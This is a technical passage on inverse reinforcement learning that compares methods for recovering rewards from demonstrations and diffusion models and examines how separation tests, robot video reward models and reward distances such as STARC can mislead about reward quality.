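To test the reward, Ji and colleagues trained new agents for 200,000 steps with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They used two RoboMimic tasks: Square, where an arm fits a square nut onto a peg, and Transport, where two arms pass a hammer from one container to another. A reward for success alone slowed early learning because the agents had to succeed by chance before receiving any signal. The raw energy, with its sign reversed so that good actions score high, gave feedback at every step, but progress soon levelled off. Ji and colleagues explain that maximising likelihood under the demonstrations can encourage an agent to stay in common states instead of moving towards the goal.

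The remedy, called centring, subtracts a baseline from each state's rewards. The program draws 16 random actions, averages their energies, and rewards the agent for choosing an action with lower energy than that average. Agents trained with this reward succeeded almost as often as agents trained on a detailed reward built from the true task. Success with the centred reward reached 95.3% on Square, the same as the imitation policy. Adding the reward for success to the centred energy worked best.

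The corridor shows why a Q-function makes a poor reward even when it is exactly right. Suppose someone uses the true optimal value of each button press as its reward. A robot in cell 3 can walk to the goal or step back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever. These are the discounted returns, with γ = 0.9:

| Reward for each press | Walk to the goal | Step back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.9 | 0 |
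| Q | 1.8 | 8.57 |
| Q minus the value of the state | 0 | −0.9 |
| Q minus the average over both buttons | 0.171 | 0 |

Q already includes the future reward for reaching the goal, so a robot that receives Q as its reward at every step is rewarded repeatedly for the same arrival and gets the highest total by never arriving.

Subtracting the state's value fixes this and gives the advantage, which is exactly the shaped table from earlier. In the soft version, the advantage equals λ log π(a | s), the reward that fits any expert. Ji and colleagues say that their analysis recovers the soft advantage, or the soft Q-function up to a term that depends on the state. So even with the right constant, this kind of reward fails after the partial rewiring, as the shaped table did.

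Centring also fixes the corridor example, but it doesn't solve every problem. In the two-position example, let λ = 1 and draw the random actions from a standard normal distribution, as EnergyFlow does. After centring, the best action earns 2 in the first position and 10 in the second, the reverse of their true values. The baseline has replaced the arbitrary constant with one that is large wherever random actions are much worse than the expert's. An agent that can choose its position would therefore have a reason to stay in the second.

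Ji and colleagues acknowledge that an offset depending only on the state can change the best policy, unless it has the form of potential shaping. They add that the offset doesn't matter for comparing actions within a state. This is true when an agent looks one step ahead, but SAC adds up rewards over many steps, so the offset does matter for SAC. They attribute the success of centring to basing the reward on transitions between states, but the formula contains no next state. A more likely explanation is that centring removes most of the repeated reward for the future, as it does in the corridor.

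The reward test is still more informative than the imitation scores, because the agents started from scratch. But they practised the same tasks the expert had demonstrated, and the comparison included no reward from another IRL method. Three earlier methods that train a policy with SAC on a learned reward averaged between 61.7% and 69.8% on RoboMimic. The 93.8% reported beside them comes from actions EnergyFlow generated itself, not from a policy trained on its reward, so the gap doesn't measure the quality of the reward.

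### LFIRL's three stages

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same identity but goes on to recover a reward from Q. Its method, LFIRL, trains a diffusion policy on the demonstrations and then runs three stages in order, once each.

The first stage recovers a soft Q-function. A network learns to output a Q whose slope matches the diffusion policy's score. In their version of the expert model, the expert starts from a reference policy μ and shifts towards better actions:

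π(a | s) = μ(a | s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ).

The program therefore subtracts the reference policy's score before matching the slopes. It also pushes the Q of each recorded action above the Q of slightly altered actions by a set margin. This margin requirement conflicts somewhat with the model, since a noisy expert sometimes takes an action worse than nearby ones.

The stage then estimates V, the number that makes the average of exp((Q − V)/λ) over the reference policy's actions equal to 1. If the reference policy is equally likely to choose either of two actions, with Q-values of 1 and 0, and λ = 1, then V ≈ 0.62. With continuous actions the average is hard to compute exactly, so a second network learns V by minimising the average of exp(z) − z − 1, where z = (Q − V)/λ. Setting the derivative with respect to V to zero gives the same condition.

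The second stage chooses the missing constant for each state, b(s), to make the implied rewards small on average. It also discourages large constants and requires the value of any state where the task has ended to be 0.

The third stage rearranges the equation for the soft Q-function to compute the reward:

r = Q(s, a) − γV(s′).

Chen and colleagues call this enforcing Bellman consistency, after the Bellman equation, which links the values of successive states. A final network learns to predict r from the state and action.

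Taking this difference makes the unknown constant much less dangerous than it is in EnergyFlow. If Q and V are both too high by b(s), the computed reward becomes

[Q(s, a) + b(s)] − γ[V(s′) + b(s′)] = r + b(s) − γb(s′),

which is potential shaping with Φ = −b. As long as b is 0 in the final states, the best policy does not change. In theory, only the requirement about final states is needed to get the behaviour right, and the rest of the second stage just picks one reward from the shaped family.

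Preferring small rewards may not select the true one. The squared entries of the original corridor table add up to 1, while those of the shaped table add up to about 0.09. Both tables are consistent with a value of 0 at the goal, so the shaped table meets the criterion better if every cell and button counts equally. LFIRL does recover a full reward, with one number per action that an agent can add up over time, but convention determines which of the compatible rewards it returns.

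The choice of reference policy is another convention, and it affects the results. On three simulated walking and swimming robots, Chen and colleagues compared a uniform reference policy with one that varied by state:

| Robot | Uniform reference | State-dependent reference | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 285 | 208 | 316 |
| Walker2d | 4,933 | 4,722 | 5,861 |
| Hopper | 3,414 | 3,868 | 4,098 |

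Expert demonstrations alone are not enough to separate the reward from an unknown reference policy. The method also requires recordings of the reference policy acting in the environment.

### How LFIRL's rewards performed

Chen and colleagues trained new SAC agents on LFIRL's rewards in three mazes and a simulated kitchen. They report that LFIRL was the best method, or close to it, in most of these settings. They also compared each learned reward with the true one on the same state-action samples, using the Pearson correlation, which measures whether the two rise and fall together in proportion, and the Spearman correlation, which measures whether they rank the samples in the same order.

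| Maze | Pearson | Spearman | Success of new agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.83 | 0.91 | 98% |
| Medium | 0.76 | 0.82 | 39% |
| Large | 0.84 | 0.87 | 31% |

The large maze has the highest Pearson correlation and the lowest success rate. The success rate is probably low partly because bigger mazes are harder to learn under any reward. Even so, knowing that the learned reward has a correlation of 0.84 with the true reward does little to help a user predict whether an agent trained on the learned one will reach the goal.

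LFIRL's correlations averaged 0.77 and 0.85 across the six main tasks. The next-best averages were 0.69, for a maximum-likelihood IRL method, and 0.76, for a diffusion discriminator called DIFO.

On two other tasks, Chen and colleagues tested the rewards by classification instead of training new agents. In Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, and in Adroit Pen, a robotic hand turns a pen. The researchers collected equal numbers of good and bad trajectories and measured how accurately each reward separated them. They take the results as evidence that LFIRL's reward captures meaningful differences in behaviour. The test can expose a poor reward. An earlier method, Offline ML-IRL, classified 66.00% of trajectories correctly on Pen but only 42.67% on Push-T, below the 50% expected from guessing. Its reward on Push-T still had a Pearson correlation of 0.45 with the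 true reward, so a reward can correlate moderately with the true reward on single steps and still misclassify whole trajectories. LFIRL's correlations were 0.72 and 0.81 on Push-T and 0.79 and 0.85 on Pen.

Removing the offset b(s) made results worse across the tasks tested. Chen and colleagues take this as support for their calibration, but the algebra above implies that most of the offset should not affect the best policy. The drop could come from wrong values at final states, which reward or penalise an agent for finishing, or from large offsets that make learning harder. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

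Success depends heavily on the settings of the first stage. In the small maze, it was 98% with a margin of 1, but 57% with a margin of 0.5 and 61% with a margin of 2. Tuning the margin by trying several values requires a known reward, so someone who has only demonstrations needs another way to choose it. More diffusion noise also lowered success, as the approximation behind the score would suggest. Multiplying the noise by 8 cut success in the small maze to 68%.

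LFIRL's clearest gain is speed. Including the time to train the diffusion policy, it took 41% to 69% less time than the fastest competing method on each task. On the kitchen task, for example, it took 1.87 hours, compared with 3.33 for the fastest competitor. A user who wants a policy that optimises the reward still has to train one afterwards.

### Rewards from the difference between two models

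Another solution to the missing constant is to compare two generative models, as *Beyond Imitation* (2025) does with language models. The log-probability that a fine-tuned model gives each token is, under the usual assumptions, a task reward plus a potential-shaping term, which makes it a candidate for a reward. But log-probabilities are never positive, so an extra token can never raise an answer's total, which penalizes long answers. *Beyond Imitation* therefore subtracts the log-probability under a checkpoint saved earlier in the fine-tuning. A token whose probability rose from 0.25 to 0.5 then gets a reward of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and one whose probability fell gets a negative reward. This measures what the model learned after the checkpoint, so anything the checkpoint already did equally well gets no reward, however important it is to the task.

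Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023), in *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, introduced the equivalent for diffusion models. They take a base model, trained on low-reward or undirected behaviour, and an expert model, trained on high-reward behaviour. Both generate whole trajectories x, including the states. The relative reward ρ is a function whose slope equals the difference between the two scores:

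∇ρ(x) = ∇ log p_expert(x) − ∇ log p_base(x).

Integrating gives ρ(x) = log(p_expert(x)/p_base(x)) plus a single constant for all trajectories. There is no separate unknown constant for each state because the models cover states as well as actions. If the expert's trajectories are the base model's trajectories reweighted by exp(return), then ρ is the return, up to that constant. Otherwise, ρ is a log-likelihood ratio, up to the same constant, and measures how much more likely a trajectory is under the expert model than under the base model.

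Nuti and colleagues prove that the difference between the two models' scores is the only correction that turns the base model's denoising process into the expert's. Real networks have errors, so the difference between their outputs may not be the slope of any function. EnergyFlow avoids this problem by using a single energy function. Nuti and colleagues instead look for the function whose slope is closest to the difference. They add noise to recorded trajectories and train a reward network so that its slope matches the difference between the two models' outputs. This needs no simulator or reinforcement learning.

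They tested the method in four mazes with eight goal positions each. The base model learned from trajectories between random points, and each expert model from trajectories to one goal. A simple classifier that saw only the learned reward could tell expert from base trajectories with an average accuracy of 83.76%, ranging from 65.33% to 97.26% across the goals. Perfect accuracy was unlikely because some of the random trajectories resemble the expert's. The learned reward peaked at the true goal in 78.12% of cases. In the rest, an agent seeking the highest reward could end up in the wrong part of the maze.

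Steering the base model with the reward means shifting the trajectory at each denoising step in the direction that raises ρ. On three simulated running robots, this improved average performance from 27.75 to 32.36, with most of the gain from one robot, Walker2d. Steering with an ordinary classifier, trained to distinguish the two datasets, reached only 27.84. On a better model that was not used to train them, the same rewards raised the average from 71.44 to 78.78, while the classifier raised it to 75.65. The second result is stronger because, in the first, steering just adds back the difference between the two models that the reward was fitted to.

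Nuti and colleagues also compared the image generator Stable Diffusion with a version modified to avoid harmful images. The learned reward distinguished the two models' images with over 90% accuracy, and the images with the lowest reward typically contained disturbing or hateful material. The main difference between the models here was the one the designers intended. If the safer version had also produced brighter images, the learned reward would have been higher for brighter images too.

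### Diffusion models as discriminators

The ratio in Nuti and colleagues' method is the same kind of quantity that an ideal GAIL discriminator estimates, but with a fixed base model in place of the changing learner. DRAIL and DIFO, both from 2024, and SD2AIL, from December 2025, keep the changing learner and use a diffusion model as the discriminator. A diffusion model generally removes noise more accurately from the kind of behaviour it was trained on. The discriminator therefore denoises an example twice, once as expert behaviour and once as learner behaviour, and the label that gives the smaller error is more likely to be correct.

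*Diffusion Imitation from Observation* introduced DIFO, which evaluates only the change from one state to the next, so it can learn from demonstrations that do not record the expert's actions. DIFO was designed mainly to reduce how much practice and careful tuning this kind of imitation needs.

These discriminators still compare the expert with the current learner, so in theory they too end up giving every input the same score. In practice, the saved discriminators still correlate with the true rewards. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, DIFO averaged correlations of 0.68 and 0.76, DRAIL 0.63 and 0.71, and AIRL, which uses an ordinary network, 0.66 and 0.74. On this measure, using diffusion made little difference to how well the trained discriminators matched the true reward.

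## Testing whether the reward separates expert from non-expert behaviour

The easiest way to check any reward is to score recordings with it. The expert's recordings should score higher than recordings of behaviour the expert would reject. This separation test needs no simulator or new training, which is probably why it is so common. LFIRL's sorting of good and bad trajectories is an example.

### From scores to an AUC

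The procedure has four steps:

1. Before fitting the reward, set some demonstrations aside.
2. Collect negatives, which are recordings of non-expert behaviour, and keep these out of the fitting too.
3. Freeze the reward and score each recording, usually by its return. (Some models output a single score for a whole recording.)
4. Compare every held-out demonstration with every negative. Count 1 if the demonstration scores higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise, and take the average.

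The average is called the AUC, or "area under the curve", because it equals the area under a curve on a graph. Suppose two demonstrations score 5 and 3, and three negatives score 4, 3 and 1. The demonstration scores higher in four of the six pairs, ties in one and scores lower in one, so the AUC is (4 + 0.5)/6 = 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a reward that ranks every pair backwards gives 0.

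The tester should hold out whole recordings, because neighbouring frames of one video are nearly identical, and splitting them would put near-copies of training frames in the test set. With too few recordings, a reward can also score perfectly by chance. A reward that assigns scores at random gets a perfect AUC one time in 20 with three demonstrations and three negatives, but only one time in 12,870 with eight of each.

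Adding up rewards also lets the length of a recording affect its score. If beginners drop the pole early in a balancing task, a reward of 1 per second separates them from experts perfectly, even though it doesn't depend on anything the expert did. A reward of −1 per second does the same in a race, where beginners take longer to finish.

### Choosing the negatives

Suppose every recording in the corridor starts in cell 1, and the expert walks straight to the red tile in cell 5. The three kinds of negative come from a robot that presses "left" throughout, one that runs out of battery in cell 4, and one that steps back from cell 4 to cell 3 before going on to cell 5. The table gives the AUC of four rewards against each kind of negative, with γ = 0.9.

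| Reward | Never leaves cell 1 | Stops in cell 4 | Arrives after a step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for reaching cell 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 for reaching a red tile | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 for reaching cell 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 for each press of "right" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

All four rewards pass against the robot that never leaves cell 1. The reward for reaching cell 3 fails against the robot with the flat battery, which gets there as early as the expert. The reward for pressing "right" fails only against the detour, which earns 3.96 to the expert's 3.44 because it takes five presses of "right" instead of four. The red-tile reward is also wrong, but it passes every comparison in the table.

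Random actions are the easiest non-expert behaviour to collect and usually the easiest to distinguish from the expert's. Recordings of other tasks better test whether the reward depends on the task, although a reward that responds only to the room or the objects can still pass. Failed attempts are harder to distinguish because the robot often reaches for the right object with roughly the right motion. A near miss gets everything right except one detail, such as which bowl the apple ends up in. The tester has to know which details the expert cares about to construct a near miss, so the test depends partly on the tester's understanding of the task.

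Recordings of the policy in training are the most relevant negatives because they show what a learner does when it pursues the reward. They become less useful as the policy improves. Once the policy matches the expert, their behaviour is the same, so even the true reward separates them with an AUC of only 0.5. GAIL's discriminator stops distinguishing them for the same reason. From then on, someone has to judge each recording and use only the failures as negatives.

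Most robot datasets contain few failures, so researchers often create them from successes. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 robot reward models, describes what a model can learn from each method. Playing a video backwards teaches it that backward motion is bad, but real failures, such as dropping a cup, happen forwards in time. Cutting a video short teaches it to give partial credit for unfinished work. Pairing a video with the wrong instruction teaches it to check whether the robot did the right task, but only coarsely, so it may miss failures that match most of the instruction, such as putting the right object in the wrong place.

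A model can also learn to recognise the method used to make the negative examples. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources, where three quarters of the failures had happened naturally. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing gives 0.5. Guardian, a model built to detect robot failures, scored 0.85 on a set of edited recordings released by its own developers, the highest of any model on that set. It averaged 0.63 across all the sources that contained both successes and failures. Another model, RoboFAC-7B, answered "failure" almost every time, so it scored perfectly on the one source that contained only failures and averaged 0.51 on the rest.

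### How a wrong reward passes

To expose the red-tile reward, the tester has to move the tile. Put it in cell 2 and record the expert again, still walking from cell 1 to cell 5. The expert now crosses the tile on the first press and earns 1 under the red-tile reward. Of ten negatives that also start in cell 1, suppose eight never leave it and two walk to cell 2 and stop there. The eight score 0, and the two score 1, the same as the expert. The AUC is

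0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.90.

If all ten negatives stop on the tile, every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5. If they all step on and off it, they collect the reward repeatedly and the AUC is 0. The reward for reaching cell 5 has an AUC of 1.0 in every case.

The red-tile reward is equally wrong in every case, but its score ranges from 1.0 to 0 depending on where the tile is and what the negatives do. The 0.90 is perhaps the most dangerous result, because it looks like the score of a good reward with a little noise. Looking at the pairs the reward failed to rank correctly would help more than the average does, since both tied negatives are standing on the tile.

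A reward can also pass this test by detecting the expert's style. Suppose a person recorded the demonstrations by hand, pausing for half a second between presses, and an untrained program produced the negatives without pausing. A reward of 1 for each press that follows a pause gives every demonstration a positive return and every negative a return of 0, so its AUC is 1.0. A robot trained on this reward can keep collecting it by repeatedly pressing "left" with a pause before each press. Further demonstrations by the same person would not reveal the problem, but recordings of that person deliberately walking the wrong way would.

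A reward that only encodes a cloned policy can pass this test. If the expert presses "right" 99% of the time, using the logarithm of the expert's policy as the reward gives −0.01 for each press of "right" and −4.6 for each press of "left". This reward separates the expert from robots that press "left", so passing the test against such robots is no evidence that inverse reinforcement learning recovered more than cloning would have.

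The AUC also ignores the size of the differences. Suppose one reward gives 0 for a failed job, 1 for an adequate one and 10 for an excellent one, and another gives 0, 1 and 1.1. Both rank all recordings the same way, so no separation test can distinguish them. But they can lead an agent to act differently when it must choose between a certain adequate job and a gamble with a 20% chance of an excellent job and an 80% chance of failure. The adequate job gives 1 under both rewards, while the gamble's expected reward is 2 under the first and 0.22 under the second, so the agent takes the gamble only under the first.

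### How a good reward fails

Potential shaping does not change the best policy, but it can reverse the ranking of recordings that start or end in different states. In the earlier example, where the potential was the cell number, the robots stranded in cells 2 and 4 scored 0.8 and 1.916. The expert's walk from cell 1 scored 0.729 − 1 = −0.271, so the AUC against those robots is 0.

Different starting points can also make an expert score lower than a non-expert. An expert who starts in cell 4 scores 1 − 4 = −3, while a robot that starts in cell 1 and pushes against the wall forever scores −1. The tester can avoid both problems by comparing only recordings with the same start and letting each one run until the task ends or until discounting makes the remaining rewards negligible.

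Luck can also lower the AUC of a perfect reward. Suppose the expert takes a bet that pays 1 with 90% probability, and a beginner takes one that pays 1 with 50% probability. Under the true reward, the expert does better than the beginner in 45% of pairs and ties in 50%, so the AUC is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. No reward based on the outcome alone could give a higher AUC. The expert's average return is still higher, at 0.9 compared with the beginner's 0.5.

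### What a pass or a fail justifies

A pass justifies using the reward to sort more recordings like those in the test. It does not justify training a policy on the reward, because a policy in training soon produces behaviour unlike any of the negatives. A pass also rules out every candidate reward that would have failed. In the corridor, passing against the detour rules out two of the four rewards. Passing with harder negatives rules out more, but the red tile reward remains a candidate until someone tests with the tile moved.

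Failing the test can be more conclusive than passing it, provided the comparison was fair. The recordings must share their starting points and run to the end, the labels must be correct, and there must be enough recordings to average out luck. If the reward still scores behaviour the expert would reject above the expert's own, it does not capture what the expert wanted in that setting. If any of these conditions is not met, the tester should fix the test before discarding the reward.

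### GRACE and rewards written as code

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, built an entire IRL method around separation. In their system, developed at Apple and published in January 2026, a language model writes the reward as a Python program. An evolutionary search then keeps the programs that best distinguish expert states from negative ones:

1. The language model gets some demonstrations and writes an initial set of reward programs.
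2. The search picks a program, favouring those with high fitness. It shows the language model the code, some states that the program scored badly, and the scores.
3. The language model writes a revised version. After each batch of revisions, the search keeps the best programs and discards the rest.
4. After up to 100 rounds, the search returns the best program. Optionally, a policy trains on it, and the policy's recordings join the negatives for another search.

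The fitness of a reward r is

f(r) = E_expert[log D(s)] + E_negative[log(1 − D(s))],

where D is AIRL's discriminator with r in place of f. This value can never rise above 0. When Sapora and colleagues report a fitness or accuracy of 1.0, they mean that every expert state scored above every negative one.

They ran the search on 20 levels of BabyAI, a grid world with instructions such as "open the red door". The demonstrations came from a program that solves each level optimally, and the negative examples came from an untrained agent. Because a level ends on success, they counted only the last state of each demonstration as expert behaviour. With eight demonstrations per level, accuracy on the held-out recordings was 1.0 on every level. With enough demonstrations, a single negative recording was sufficient for an accuracy of 0.95.

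For AndroidControl, a collection of recordings of people using phone apps, the demonstrations were of setting timers and using the stopwatch in the Clock app. The roughly 800 negatives came from other apps, such as Calculator and Calendar. Accuracy again reached 1.0, but a program that checked only whether the Clock app was open could have done about as well.

The timer program that Sapora and colleagues print is much better than that. It extracts the requested duration from the instruction, gives 0.2 for opening the Timer tab, adds partial credit for correct digits, and gives 100 when all the digits match. These details could not have come from the Calculator negatives, so they probably came from the demonstrations and from what the language model had learned about timers in training. The program also gives the full 100 before anyone has started the timer. That may be right if the task is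 only to enter the time, but it is wrong if the user wants the timer to run. A person can spot this by reading the code, which is an advantage over a neural network. The separation test could not have found it, because no recording in the Calendar app contains a correctly set timer that isn't running.

Sapora and colleagues then trained agents on the evolved rewards and, for comparison, on the true reward, which agents receive only when they succeed. On 16 of the 20 BabyAI levels, agents trained on the evolved reward did at least as well as those trained on the true reward. The table gives success rates on six levels, including the one with the evolved reward's largest shortfall. GAIL used 2,000 demonstrations per level.

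| Level | True reward | GRACE reward | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDoorLoc | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| GoToDoor | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| OpenTwoDoors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Open | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| OpenMatchingDoor | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| SortColors | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The evolved reward can beat the true one because it gives feedback before the agent succeeds. But success rates ranged from 0 to 1 across these levels, even though accuracy was 1.0 on all of them.

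In OpenMatchingDoor, the agent has to find a key and open the door of the same colour. The cause of the shortfall there is unclear, but an untrained agent may seldom open any door. If so, a reward for opening the nearest door would pass the test and send the agent through the wrong one. In SortColors, the tie at 0 is little evidence about the reward, since agents could not learn the level with the true reward either.

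A correct reward can have a perfect separation score and still be hard to learn from. On the OpenTwoDoors level, agents first got stuck with such a reward because it gave too little guidance along the way. Sapora and colleagues then gave the language model complete demonstrations and asked for a reward that rises steadily over each one. Agents trained on the new reward solved the level.

Some of the evolved rewards were wrong. In OpenTwoDoors, the search often produced a reward that ignored the order of the doors. In SortColors, it sometimes produced one that required the agent to pick up and drop both balls, no matter where. Sapora and colleagues say that adding a relevant negative example easily fixes such errors. But someone has to notice the error first, which requires knowing the goal that the demonstrations were supposed to convey.

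They also suggest treating everything the learner does as a negative, which requires no such knowledge. They did this for ten rounds on four simulated robots. On the four-legged Ant, agents trained on the evolved rewards scored 5,707 with one language model and 6,085 with another, compared with 6,239 for agents trained on the true reward. However, once the learner starts to succeed, its successes also count as negatives, and the search may then favour a reward that penalises them.

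### Reward models for robot videos

The largest separation tests come from robotics, where one model scores many tasks. Each model takes a video and an instruction, such as "pull the drawer out", and estimates how well the robot did. These models go beyond classical IRL by training on labelled failures as well as demonstrations. Most start from a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that accepts images and text.

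Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues published one such model in *RoboReward* (January 2026). Their main data source was Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations with almost no failures. To create negative examples, they kept a video and changed its instruction. For example, they relabelled a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot as partial progress on "place pepper in the shelf" and as a complete failure at "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut videos short and added natural successes and failures from RoboArena, where people compare robot policies on real tasks. Each video got a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect).

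The training set had 45,072 videos and the test set had 2,831. A person checked all the test videos, and their task descriptions did not appear in training. Lee and colleagues measured the average distance between the predicted and correct scores, which is stricter than an AUC because it penalises errors of scale. The larger version of RoboReward had the lowest error of 22 models, at 0.665. GPT-5 mini came next with 0.691, and the vision-language model that RoboReward started from had 0.892.

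They also trained the smaller version without the manufactured negatives:

| Training data for the smaller model | Error on the whole test | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any manufactured negatives | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Training on manufactured failures made almost no difference on RoboArena, where the test failures were natural. It helped on the other tests, where the failures came from the same manufacturing process as the training ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that natural failures from a single type of robot are too narrow and that manufactured ones supply the missing variety, but the improvement may instead come from this similarity between the training and test failures.

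The results from *FailBench* fit the less flattering explanation better. Across its sources, the larger RoboReward had an average balanced accuracy of 0.62, lower than the model it started from, and it missed every failure in the failure-only source. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. Some of these failures may be impossible to judge from video. When success depended on whether two small parts had made contact, no model scored above 0.60.

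RoboReward was nevertheless useful for training. In 20 trials per task on a real robot arm, training with its rewards raised success at moving a toy monkey from 5% to 50% and at opening a drawer from 10% to 80%. When a person supplied the rewards, success was 75% and 90%, respectively. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of policies trained on it. Most of the reward models they compared were snapshots of the same model at different points in training, so the correlation may be weaker between models that make different kinds of mistakes.

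### Ranking failures in Robometer and RoboJev

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, March 2026) trains a model on comparisons between videos as well as on progress scores. The dataset has more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, including many failed attempts. During training, the model has to pick which of two videos better follows an instruction. The worse video shows a failed attempt, a different task, or a success with part of it played backwards. Both videos always have eight frames, so the model cannot use length to tell which is better.

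The test used 976 recordings from three institutions, none of which appeared in the training data of any model tested. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues measured ranking with Kendall's τ, the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Robometer scored 0.64, and the two versions of RoboReward scored 0.50 and 0.47. If every pair has a definite right order, a τ of 0.64 means Robometer ranked 82% of pairs correctly, counting each tie as half correct.

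They also reported how closely a model's scores follow the passage of time in successful videos. Comparing versions of Robometer shows how little this second measure depends on recognising failure:

| Training | Correlation with time | Kendall's τ | Gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress scores only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

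Liang, Lin and colleagues make the same point with a control that ignores the video and outputs the elapsed time. Its output correlates perfectly with time, better than all the models they tested, but its τ is 0. The correlation test contains only successes, so it can't penalise the control for misjudging failures.

Training a real robot put the reward models in the same order as the ranking test. A policy that started with a 20% success rate reached 85% when trained with Robometer and 55% with RoboReward. According to Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, RoboReward often gave its maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. RoboReward's training had included wrong instructions to prevent this, but swapping instructions is apparently less effective than including examples of a robot reaching for the wrong object.

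RoboJev (Chen, October 2026) outputs the probability that an attempt succeeded. Chen trained it on 52,598 recordings, with shortened videos and mismatched instructions as extra negative examples. It takes ten frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other camera. The table compares its AUC with those of Robometer and the model Chen started from.

| Test recordings | RoboJev | Starting model | Robometer |
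|---|---|---|---|
| 268 from a robot type in the training data | 0.993 | 0.979 | 0.777 |
| 459 from unfamiliar labs and robots | 0.890 | 0.900 | 0.818 |

RoboJev ranks 0.7% of pairs incorrectly on the familiar robot and 11% in unfamiliar labs, where the extra training brought no measurable benefit. The first row alone would therefore greatly overstate how well the model works in a new lab.

In Robometer's second result, the AUC was a respectable 0.818, but balanced accuracy was only 59.8% when Chen counted every score above 0.5 as a success. The scores are in roughly the right order, but 0.5 is the wrong cut-off. Before a robot could use the model to decide when to stop, somebody would have to choose a different cut-off using labelled recordings from that robot.

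RoboJev also had an AUC of 0.984 on 135 videos that hobbyists and other users had shared online. Chen began with 200 videos and excluded 65 with unclear outcomes. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring accuracy, since there is no right answer to compare with, but in use the model will also give a probability for unclear videos. Nobody has yet measured how well a policy learns from RoboJev's scores.

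### Harder negatives

Liang, Lin and colleagues built a test around failures that look like success. They labelled 1,117 videos of real robots to show which parts of the task were complete at each moment. In some videos, the robot makes the right motion without the intended effect, such as wiping a table with an empty gripper. In others, it uses the wrong object or destination, or completes a step and then undoes it. They tested 27 models, including general-purpose ones.

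Scores for whole videos were fairly reliable. On tasks where the robot completed more in some attempts than in others, the best models picked the most complete attempt at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice. The tenth of videos that Robometer or RoboReward scored highest contained about twice the usual share of complete successes. But three of the models gave at least half of the deceptive failures a score typical of a success.

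Moment-by-moment scores were much worse. When the robot lost progress, the smaller RoboReward lowered its score only 4% of the time and Robometer 26%. General-purpose models detected dropped objects fairly often but barely reacted when the robot put something in the wrong place. This makes sense because, unlike a drop, a wrong placement looks like progress unless you check the instruction.

Many models also gave a progress score when the camera showed no part of the task, and none of them could report that the view was insufficient.

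These weaknesses matter less when choosing the best of several finished attempts, which requires only a good ranking of whole videos, and the best models provide that. They matter more in training, because a policy can find behaviour that the model overrates and repeat it. For example, *CriticHack* (2026) reports that in its drawer task, training on Robometer or RoboReward made robots succeed more often but also open the wrong drawer more often, while training on the true reward increased only the successes.

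## Comparing rewards, retraining and changing the environment

A separation test scores recorded behaviour, but a policy in training soon does things that aren't in the recordings. More demanding tests either compare the learned reward with the true one across all situations, or train a new policy on the learned reward and look at what it does.

### Measuring the distance to a known reward

In a simulation, the researcher wrote the true reward and can compare the learned one with it. Subtracting one reward table from the other is not enough, because rescaling and potential shaping can make two tables look different even when they lead to the same behaviour. Two rewards can also be nearly equal but have opposite effects, such as 0.001 and −0.001 for the same event.

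Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that removes these differences first. One version has three steps:

1. Remove shaping. Choose any fixed policy π and compute V(s), its expected return from each state under the reward R. Replace each reward with c(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s).
2. Normalise. Divide all the entries by the square root of the sum of their squares, so that scale no longer matters.
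3. Subtract one normalised reward from the other, and take the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

The first step removes shaping because adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward lowers V(s) by Φ(s). The +γΦ(s′) from the reward then cancels the −γΦ(s′) from the value, and the two Φ(s) terms also cancel.

For the corridor, let π always press "right". Every entry for "right" becomes 0, and each entry for "left" becomes the gain or loss from pressing "left" once and "right" from then on.

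| Reward | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −0.073 | −0.154 | −0.171 | −0.190 | 0 |
| Shaped table | −0.073 | −0.154 | −0.171 | −0.190 | 0 |
| True reward plus 0.1 for progress | −0.107 | −0.215 | −0.217 | −0.219 | 0.09 |
| 1 for each press of "right" | −0.344 | 0.385 | 0.539 | 0.710 | 1.91 |

The largest possible distance is 2, and the last reward's distance is close to that because stepping back from cells 2 to 4 lets the robot press "right" more often. A different π would change the distances, but not which of them are 0.

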